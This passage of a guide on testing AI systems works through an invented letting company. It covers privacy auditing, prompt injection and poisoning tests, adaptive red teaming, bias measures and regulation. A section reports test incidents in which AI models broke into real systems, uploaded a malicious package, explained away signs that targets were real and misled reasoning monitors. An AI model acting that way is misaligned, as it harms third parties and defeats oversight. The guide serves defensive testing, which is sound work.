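The inequality also limits membership inference. Let *S* be the set of models for which an attack would name a certain tenant as a member. The probability of *S* is the attack's true-positive rate if her record was in the training data, and its false-positive rate if it was not. The true-positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. If the rates are 0.03 and 0.001, ε must be at least ln(0.03 ÷ 0.001) = ln 30, or about 3.4.

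This figure does not allow for sampling error. With five false positives among 5,000 non-members, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends up to 0.23%, and the interval for the true-positive rate extends down to 2.6%. At those limits, the attack is only about 11 times better than chance, and ε is at least about 2.4. This calculation still assumes that the 10,000 guesses are independent, which they may not be if they all concern one model.

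Developers of neural networks mostly use DP-SGD, a training method that satisfies a slightly weaker form of differential privacy. This form adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. If δ is 1 in 100,000, the minimum of 3.4 barely changes.

Buyers should ask what counts as one record. If ε is 0.1 for each message, the guarantee for a tenant who sent 40 messages weakens to ε = 4, so including that tenant's messages in training could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 55. Differential privacy protects only the training data, so it doesn't stop the message service from looking up the wrong tenant's arrears.

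### Auditing a claim of differential privacy

DP-SGD picks training examples at random, limits the influence of each one and adds noise. *UniAud* (2025) points out that a flaw in any of these steps can raise the real risk. The mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε if the software is correct, while an attack gives a lower bound. If the software firm claimed that ε was 2, an attack establishing a minimum of 2.4 would disprove the claim. A minimum of 0.5 would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it.

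Early audits took a lot of computation because testers had to retrain the model many times, with and without a record. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke and colleagues reduced this to a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one, and trains the model once. The auditor then scores each canary, for example by how well the model predicts it, and guesses that the highest-scoring ones were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. The auditor can skip those in the middle.

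Under pure differential privacy, the chance that a guess is right is at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). If 90 out of 100 guesses are right, ε is probably at least ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2, before allowing for sampling error. Single-run audits need less training, but they can miss privacy loss that repeated training would reveal.

An auditor who arrives after a model has been trained cannot randomly choose which records it was trained on. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for this situation and compares it to an observational study, whereas the earlier audits resemble randomised trials. Records in the training data (members) may differ from other records (non-members) for reasons unrelated to the model, so the method has to correct for those differences.

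### Results on language models

Training even one large language model is expensive, so many researchers have tried attacks that need no reference models. These attacks often do no better than chance, and it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models were safe. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated this by training more than 4,000 reference models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used LiRA to attack models of seven sizes, each trained on a single pass through its data. Here the AUC measures how well the attack's scores separate members from non-members.

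| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than chance at every size tested, so at least some of the earlier failures were due to weak attacks. A supplier that had tried only those attacks could have wrongly concluded that its model revealed nothing about membership. A failed attack shows only that one method, with a certain level of access, did not work on one version of a model.

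However, the AUC never reached 0.7, and larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. This is moderately reassuring, but the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even if an attacker could confidently identify a few people.

Hayes and colleagues found that repeating training data increased the risk of membership inference. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, the AUC for membership inference rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A company that fine-tunes a model several times on a small set of its own messages should therefore not rely on results from large models trained only once on their data. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and the extraction of training data, so a supplier needs to test for both.

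Attacks are also coming to need less computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes one that focuses on the words a model predicts wrongly, where signs that a text was in the training data are stronger. It runs each text through a model twice, compared with about 42 times for an earlier method, and works without training a reference model.

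Successful attacks can also be misleading. Some researchers reported AUCs of about 0.8 after comparing texts from before a model's training cut-off with newer ones, but their attacks may only have detected which texts were newer. If the software firm compared last year's messages with this year's, an attack might detect a change in deposit law rather than whether a message was used in training. The firm should instead set aside a random sample of messages before training and use those as the non-members.

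### Testing disclosure with invented tenants

To test for disclosure in use, the letting company can create 20 accounts for invented tenants and give each a unique detail, such as arrears of £1,317.42. Testers log in as each tenant and ask about each of the other 19 in five ways, for example by name, by address or by claiming to be a flatmate. Software then searches the 1,900 replies for details that belong to another account. People should read a sample as well, because a search for "£1,317.42" would miss "just over £1,300".

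Testers should also ask for each tenant's own balance, to check that the system still answers legitimate questions. They should repeat the tests when access ought to change, such as when a joint tenant moves out. Attacks that use manipulated inputs to steal data need separate security tests.

If none of the 1,900 replies contains a leak, the true rate could still be about 1 in 630, and it could be higher for questions unlike the five that testers tried. The company should therefore also check which records the system retrieved before writing each reply. If the software never gives the model another tenant's file, the model cannot disclose it, however the question is worded.

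### What data protection authorities expect

Test results help the EU's national data protection authorities decide whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, set out the standard in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

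The EDPB expects authorities to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests. Its examples of what to test for include membership inference, repetition of training data and reconstruction of training records. Passing is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. A model open to the public may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

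Developers should record who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, and what the results were. If an authority can't confirm from these documents that the protective measures were effective, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. Authorities should also consider whether a company that uses someone else's model checked appropriately that the developer had not trained it unlawfully, so the company should ask its supplier for these records.

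The EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 30 October, so the text may still change.

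Under the draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria. No combination of details in it is unique to one person, nobody can link it to other records about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person from it. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis. To find out whether an inference depends on someone's data, the EDPB suggests comparing results with and without that person's records. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

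Under the draft, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person, but the attacker must be confident enough in the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of all the employees in an organisation but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack does not count as a success. The example supports reporting true positives at a low false-positive rate, although the EDPB sets no numerical limit.

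The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically, because attacks improve and more information becomes available to combine with the data. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of attacks further.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, announced on 8 October 2026 that ten AI companies had made or promised data protection changes (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ICO wants developers to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk, and it is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds that UK and EU guidance broadly align but differ in what developers must document. A supplier in both markets could probably run one set of tests but should check each market's documentation requirements separately.

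### The privacy cost of testing

Testing can put personal data at risk. If the letting company's staff mark 400 real replies a month, they read 4,800 a year, some of them about debt, illness or divorce. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepts that organisations may process personal data to avoid errors, but only if they have clearly specified this purpose and cannot achieve it with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. Using sensitive data to test for bias raises further questions.

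The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, recommend considering synthetic data before collecting personal data from the web for training, then filtering, anonymising or pseudonymising what remains. The same order makes sense for test data. The letting company could rewrite its fixed set of 500 old messages with invented people and homes. Changing only the names would not be enough, because a complaint about the only flat with a roof terrace would still identify the tenant. The company would still need some real messages to find out what tenants currently ask.

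Developers sometimes copy a live database into a test system, where more people can see it and security may be weaker. The company should use invented records there. If a test needs real records, staff should copy only the necessary fields and set a date for deleting them.

Logs need similar care, because a test that finds a leaked phone number may save the number in its report. Recording only the type of data and a reference to the original message is safer. Human reviewers should see names only when they need them, and the company should log which messages they open. If another firm runs the language model that grades replies, the company is sending that firm its tenants' data, so the company needs a contract that limits what the firm may keep and use.

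A test that shows one real tenant's data to another may itself be a data breach that the company has to report. This is another reason to use invented tenants.

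## Testing security

Privacy tests with invented tenants check whether data leaks when someone asks for it. Security testers also assume that someone is trying to make the system fail. A tenant who gets an odd reply will usually rephrase the question, but an attacker will try to find the cause and use it again. An error rate measured on ordinary messages is therefore a poor guide to how a system performs under attack.

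AI systems need the same security tests as other software, such as checks on passwords, access rights and missing updates. They also have weaknesses that those tests don't cover.

### What AI adds to ordinary software security

In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into content that the system reads. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. In the invented letting example, an applicant uploads a payslip containing an instruction to approve the application. If the attack works, the system gives the applicant a high score whatever the payslip shows. Prompt injection differs from a *jailbreak*, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules.

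Attackers can also poison the training data. If the software firm retrains its scoring model on records from many letting companies, a dishonest employee at one of them could add false payment histories that make certain applicants look reliable. The poisoned model may still pass an accuracy test, because its scores are wrong only for the applicants the attacker chose.

A thief can copy a model's files, or send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. Besides causing a commercial loss, the thief can then practise attacks on the copy, with no limit on attempts and no logs for the owner to read.

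All these attacks become more serious when the system is an *agent*, meaning it can use tools to act. If the letting company's message service can only write replies, a successful injection produces a bad reply, but if it can also issue refunds, the same injection could send a tenant's deposit to the attacker's bank account.

### From assets to a test plan

The letting company should first list what an attacker might want (its assets) and every route by which outsiders' content reaches the system (its entry points). Indirect entry points are easy to miss, such as a reference from a former landlord or any web page the system searches.

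Two free lists help teams find gaps in their security testing. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes ten main risks for applications built on language models. ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the steps attackers take against AI systems, from gathering information to doing damage. The OWASP list is better for checking that the team hasn't overlooked a type of weakness, while ATLAS is better for deciding at which step to block or detect an attack.

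| Entry point | Attacker's aim | Heading in OWASP's 2025 list | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded payslips | An approval | Prompt injection | Score the same payslip with and without an instruction |
| Tenants' messages | Another tenant's data | Sensitive information disclosure | Use manipulated messages to seek invented tenants' details |
| Training records | Better scores for chosen applicants | Data and model poisoning | Add altered records to a copy of the data and count how many the checks find |
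| Refund tool | Money | Excessive agency | Order a forbidden refund and see whether the software blocks it |
| Scoring interface | A copy of the model | Unbounded consumption | Send far more queries than usual and see whether anyone notices |

In the payslip test, an attack succeeds if the instruction changes the decision or moves the score beyond its normal variation. Scores may vary a little even without an attack, so testers should first score each clean payslip several times to measure that variation.

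In the refund test, staff assume that an attacker already controls the model. They give the agent the forbidden order directly and check whether the surrounding software blocks it. This is often the best test to run first because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attacks. An agent without permission to change bank details can't change them, even if it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

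### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The company should run a fixed set of attacks after every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the software that reads documents, to check that no old weakness has returned. For example, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier test periods on its GPT-6 Astra model and ran new rounds of automated red teaming.

The new rounds matter because a defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks and still fail against others. Suppose 40 of the letting company's 500 test payslips get a false approval. The supplier adds a filter, and on the next run none do. The filter may stop hidden instructions in general, or it may only recognise the wording of those 40. A real attacker whose payslip fails will change the wording. Published attack sets are even less reliable, since developers may have trained their models on them. In *The Attacker Moves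 Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defences. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero.

The company also needs periodic red teaming by people or programs that adapt their attacks to how the system responds. The red team should know how the defence works, because a determined attacker may find out. Its report should state what access it had and how many hours and attempts it used, since finding nothing in one afternoon is little evidence that the system is secure. Staff should add each successful attack to the fixed set of tests. Once the supplier has fixed the weakness, the red team should look for a way round the fix.

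Large developers combine several methods. Anthropic publishes reports called system cards with new models, and one of them has separate results for external red teaming, adaptive attacks in different settings, and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work.

### Success per attempt and per attacker

The letting company's limit for payslips with hidden instructions was 1%, but that limit is incomplete because it doesn't name a number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

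1 − 0.99^*n*

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If a company's 1% limit instead means that only 1% of attackers should succeed when each has 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Confirming a rate that low would take roughly 30,000 attempts without a success.

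Limiting the attempts is cheaper. If the company accepts only three uploads per applicant, an attacker with one account has a 3% chance of getting through instead of 63%. But the attacker could open more accounts or practise on another letting company that uses the same software. And if 100 different applicants try once each, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The limit should therefore cover all the attempts the company expects from everyone in a given period.

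Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who keeps attacking a case that the system handles well will do worse. Measuring success per attacker directly is safer. If 20 testers get 100 attempts each and three of them succeed at least once, the success rate per attacker is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%. This is the rate the company cares about, although the range is wide with so few testers.

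A low average success rate can also hide one highly effective attack. If testers try 100 different attacks ten times each, and one works every time while the rest always fail, the average success rate is 1%. Anyone who finds the one that works needs only one attempt. Testers should report the success rate of the best attack as well as the average, after testing that attack again to rule out luck.

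### What developers' figures show

Anthropic's system cards show how much test conditions matter. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, including some from tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later Anthropic results, compares that model with Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Applied (2026) gives a figure for Claude Fable 5, which was released in June.

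| Model | Setting | Basis of the rate | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Web browser | 148 cases | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use | One attempt | 0.43% | – |
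| Mythos Preview | Web browser | 148 cases | 0.7% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | – |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding setting but failed in four-fifths of cases in another. A supplier could truthfully quote only the coding result, but that figure would be no use to a company whose system reads strangers' documents.

The computer-use results also show why the formula for independent attempts gives only a rough estimate. With a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, it predicts a success rate of 86% after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

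Buyers should ask how many cases each percentage is based on. Mythos Preview's result of no successful attacks in 148 cases is good, but the 95% interval still extends to about 2.5%. For Fable 5, buyers should ask whether 0.41% is the success rate per attempt or per scenario after 200 attempts. If the rate is per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

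Newer models have generally become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. But it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, so a buyer can't infer from good injection results that a model will resist misuse by its own users.

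None of these tests used payslips, so the letting company still has to test its own system.

### Why an annual test is too slow

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can attack computer networks by testing them on simulated ones. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulation, Zero Energy, without human help in every completed run. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

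GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the test network. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) quotes the UK's AI minister as saying that nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027.

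According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The result therefore doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could break into a real company. But the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this network required.

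Suppose the letting company hired a red team in July, which used the best attack program available and found no way in. By November a newer program might have succeeded, even though the company had changed nothing. On an annual schedule, the company would still rely on the July result until the following summer. It should keep the yearly exercise, which gives skilled people time to look deeply, but also repeat the automated attacks when much stronger attacking models appear.

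Annual tests are also slow to find ordinary weaknesses. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time of year, a yearly test will find it six months after it appears, on average. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the attacks exploited new weaknesses. Many attackers use cheap open models, so they don't have to get past a leading developer's safeguards. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

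### When a test reaches real systems

The setup error in Zero Energy harmed nobody outside the test because internet access was off throughout. In September 2026, however, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and left the connection open.

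Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first account, says that 15 real systems installed the package in about an hour and that Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

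The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic only began looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the intrusion. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, having learned more, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that the targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. A sealed environment would have prevented these incidents, but testers can't count on a model to stop if the environment turns out not to be sealed.

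### Rules for isolation, permission and stopping

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices the company now requires of outside testers. These practices and the incidents suggest rules that a much smaller company can follow.

Testers should attack a copy of the system that contains only invented data and has no internet connection, apart from a link to the model if it runs elsewhere. Before each run, they should check the isolation by trying to reach an outside address that the company controls. A written statement from the supplier isn't enough, since Anthropic and its partner both wrongly believed that their environment was closed. In the letting example, the copy must also have dummy versions of the tools that send emails and issue refunds, because a successful attack could otherwise pay out real money.

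A single barrier may not contain a model. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. When a test uses a powerful attacking model, Anthropic recommends first asking that model to look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. A letting company without specialists should hire someone to do this.

The company needs written permission from the owner of every system in the test, including its software supplier and the firm that hosts the model. Attacking a system without permission can be a crime. The permission should name the systems, dates and methods, and the attacking program's instructions should contain the same limits. Anthropic advises phrasing the limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet". If testers instead tell a model that it has no internet access, and this is wrong, the model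 may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Testers should also confirm that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its target may look for a different target. Clear instructions reduce this risk but don't remove it. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the test at once. Software should watch the network traffic during the run, end the run if anything goes outside the agreed limits, and alert a named person. The software shouldn't rely on the attacking model's account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tried new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The attacking model also needs a way to abandon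 the task and report a problem. If it reaches an outside system, the company should stop all similar tests, keep the logs and tell the system's owner.

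## Testing for bias

A scoring system can be accurate on average and hard to attack, and still reject reliable applicants from one ethnic group more often than from another. Testers detect this by comparing results between groups. They have to choose which results to compare, and the same system can pass on one measure and fail on another.

### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure is the *ratio of selection rates*, where group A is the group with the highest approval rate:

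ratio = (approved in group B ÷ applicants in group B) ÷ (approved in group A ÷ applicants in group A)

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion.

In the invented letting example, the system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A (60%) and 184 of 400 in group B (46%). The ratio is 0.77, which is below the limit. To check whether chance could explain the difference, testers calculate:

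z = (*p*A − *p*B) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B))

Here *p*A and *p*B are the two approval rates, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the approval rate for both groups combined. If the system were equally likely to approve applicants from either group, z would lie outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. z is about 4.8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in approval rates.

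Suppose one small branch approves 30 of 50 applicants in group A and 9 of 20 in group B. The ratio of approval rates is 0.75, which looks worse, but z is only about 1.1, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time.

A high z shows that the approval rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80. For the larger sample, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.68 to 0.86. The letting company requires proof of a breach for this measure, and so far it has shown only that the groups differ. If the rates stayed the same, it would need about eight months of data to prove a breach, but it should start investigating now.

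If the system had approved eight more people in group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the company would have met its limit. But z would still have been about 4.1, and group B's approval rate would still have been 12 percentage points lower. The ratio would have risen by the same amount whether those eight people were reliable or certain to miss their rent. The rule also makes no allowance for chance.

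### Errors and calibration by group

Other measures take account of what applicants later do. In the letting example, a "positive" is a low score, which predicts arrears. The two error rates for each group are:

false-positive rate = reliable applicants with a low score ÷ all reliable applicants

false-negative rate = applicants with a high score who fall into arrears ÷ all applicants who fall into arrears

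Testers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. A difference in false-positive rates means reliable people in one group are more likely to lose a home they could have paid for. A difference in false-negative rates means the system misses a larger share of the bad risks in one group than in the other.

*Calibration by group* means that a score carries the same risk whichever group the applicant belongs to. For every score *s*:

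Pr(arrears | score *s*, group A) = Pr(arrears | score *s*, group B)

A system can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for each group. Suppose it gives each of 500 tenants a 20% chance of arrears and 100 of them fall into arrears, so the scores match the overall rate. If 400 of the tenants are in group A and 72 of those fall into arrears, the risk in group A is 18%. The other 28 cases come from the 100 tenants in group B, where the risk is 28%. The scores are too favourable to group B, so this kind of error doesn't always harm the smaller group.

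The company can calculate the approval ratio immediately. The other measures require a year of rent records, including those of some low-scoring applicants the company accepted at random.

### Why the measures conflict

*Precision* is the share of low scores that are correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that it is tied to the two error rates and to the *base rate*, which here is the share of applicants who would fall into arrears:

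false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect system with the same precision in both can't also have the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both. For example, two more invented groups have 1,000 applicants each and base rates of 10% and 20%. In both, the system has a precision of 50% and misses 40% of the people who will fall into arrears.

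| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Will fall into arrears | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, get a low score | 60 | 120 |
| Will pay on time | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, get a low score | 60 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

Reliable applicants in group D are more than twice as likely to get a low score as those in group C. The supplier could lower group D's false-positive rate to 6.7% and keep the miss rate at 40%, but precision in group D would then have to rise to 69%. A low score would be wrong less than a third of the time in group D, compared with half the time in group C. If the supplier instead lowered the false-positive rate to 6.7% and kept precision at 50%, the system would miss 73% of the people in group D who fall into arrears.

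Approval rates alone would not reveal the problem here. If everyone without a low score is approved, the rates are 88% and 76%, a ratio of 0.86. The overall error rate can also hide the problem. If group C had 1,800 applicants and group D had 200, 7.4% of all reliable applicants would get a low score, which is within the software firm's 8% limit.

### Who argues for which measure

The best-known dispute over testing for bias is about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in US criminal cases will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the software, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's analysis,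 arguing that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. At those rates, a test with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Some critics said that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but a large imbalance remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

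Comparing error rates is useful because it shows what happens to people who did nothing to deserve a bad score. Calibration lets staff interpret a score without knowing the applicant's group, and it is a widely accepted standard in educational and psychological testing. But a calibrated system can still harm one group more than another, and any bias in the outcomes it predicts carries over into its scores. For example, if letting staff had quietly given tenants in group A more time to pay, the records would make group B look riskier than it is.

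The main advantage of the approval ratio is that it doesn't depend on those records. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Tenant selection is somewhere in between, because a landlord has a legitimate interest in whether tenants will pay the rent.

The letting company should use the approval ratio as an early warning because it is available every month. It should set its main limit on the difference in false-positive rates between groups, because the worst thing the system can do to applicants is reject reliable ones. It should also check calibration, but it should not promise equality on every measure, because that is possible only if the groups have equal base rates or the system makes no mistakes.

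### Paired tests of language models

Group statistics can show a gap between groups but not its cause. In a *paired test*, testers send the system the same material twice, changing only a name or another sign of the person's group. Any difference in the results beyond the system's normal variation must come from that change.

Suppose the letting company takes 500 invented applications and makes two copies of each, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B, changing the payslip and bank statement to match. The system makes the same decision on both copies in 470 pairs. In 22 pairs it approves only the group A copy, and in 8 only the group B copy. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur less than 2% of the time.

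The net effect is 14 approvals in 500, or 2.8 percentage points. With 500 different applicants in each group, a gap of that size could not be distinguished from chance. Pairing makes it detectable because the applications are otherwise identical. Testers should use many names for each group, since a single name may also suggest an age or a social class, and should run each copy several times if the system's answers vary.

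*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same principle but assigned identities at random instead of comparing strict pairs. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. Among candidates with similar qualifications, women got higher scores and Black men got lower ones. At a given cut-off, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Newer models have replaced these five, so the direction of the bias may have changed, but the size of the effect is still useful for estimating how many cases a test needs.

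Testers can send the message service two versions of a tenant's question about a broken boiler, one with an added phrase such as "after Friday prayers" or "my husband and I". People who can't see which version they are marking then check whether both replies give the correct advice and the same offer of a repair date.

A paired test finds only bias that the changed detail triggers. If the system gives lower scores to people from a postcode where many members of group B live, swapping only the names will not reveal that bias.

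### Proxies, missing data and small groups

A postcode of this kind is a *proxy*, an input that carries information about a person's group. A system can therefore still use information about ethnicity after ethnicity itself is removed from the data. Testers can check how well the remaining inputs predict ethnicity, then remove the strongest predictors one at a time and measure how accuracy and the approval ratio change. If removing the postcode raises the ratio from 0.77 to 0.85 and barely affects accuracy, the company has little reason to keep using the postcode.

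All of these comparisons of real applicants require knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose that, of the 2,000 people who apply each month, 1,400 are known to be in groups A and B, and the other 600 did not state their ethnicity. The system approved 330 of those 600. Even if the company knew that 500 of the 600 were in group A and 100 in group B, the true ratio could be from 0.59 to 1.03, depending on which of them the system approved. The company should ask for ethnicity on a separate voluntary form, explain why, and keep the answers from the staff and software that make decisions.

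Some companies instead estimate ethnicity from surnames and addresses. This usually makes a gap look smaller, because each estimated group includes people from the other. If the estimate is wrong for one in ten people in each group, regardless of whether they were approved, the ratio in the letting example will appear to be 0.83 instead of 0.77, and the system will seem to meet its limit.

Testing combinations of characteristics can reveal a gap that separate tests miss. Suppose half of each group are women, and the system approves 32% of women in group B and 60% of everyone else. Group B's overall approval rate is still 46%. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.87, which meets the limit, but the ratio of group B women's approval rate to everyone else's is 0.53.

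Groups that combine several characteristics quickly become small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, with an average of 67 applicants a month and far fewer in some. The company can pool several months of data, and it can use paired tests for any combination because the applicants are invented. If it tests all 30, some will appear to show bias by chance, so it has to correct for the number of comparisons.

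### Sensitive data under EU law

Cooley notes that the Commission had proposed a broader permission to use ethnicity data to look for bias, but legislators restored the stricter "strictly necessary" condition. Orrick lists safeguards that include considering non-sensitive or synthetic data first, replacing names with codes, controlling access, limiting onward sharing and deleting the data in time.

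The letting company should begin with paired tests on invented applicants, which don't require data on anyone's ethnicity. Those tests can't show how postcodes or income rules affect real applicants. Explaining that limit in writing would help the company argue that it needs real applicants' ethnicity data.

Deletion is harder to plan. The company can calculate approval ratios within a month and then delete the ethnicity data, but it must keep the data until the rent records are a year old to compare false-positive rates. It should decide in advance which comparisons to make and set a deletion date for each.

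### What New York City's audits show

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes New York City's Local Law 144 as one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm. The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, so it would not apply to tenant scoring. Employers must commission an audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city has been able to enforce the law since July 2023. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 a day.

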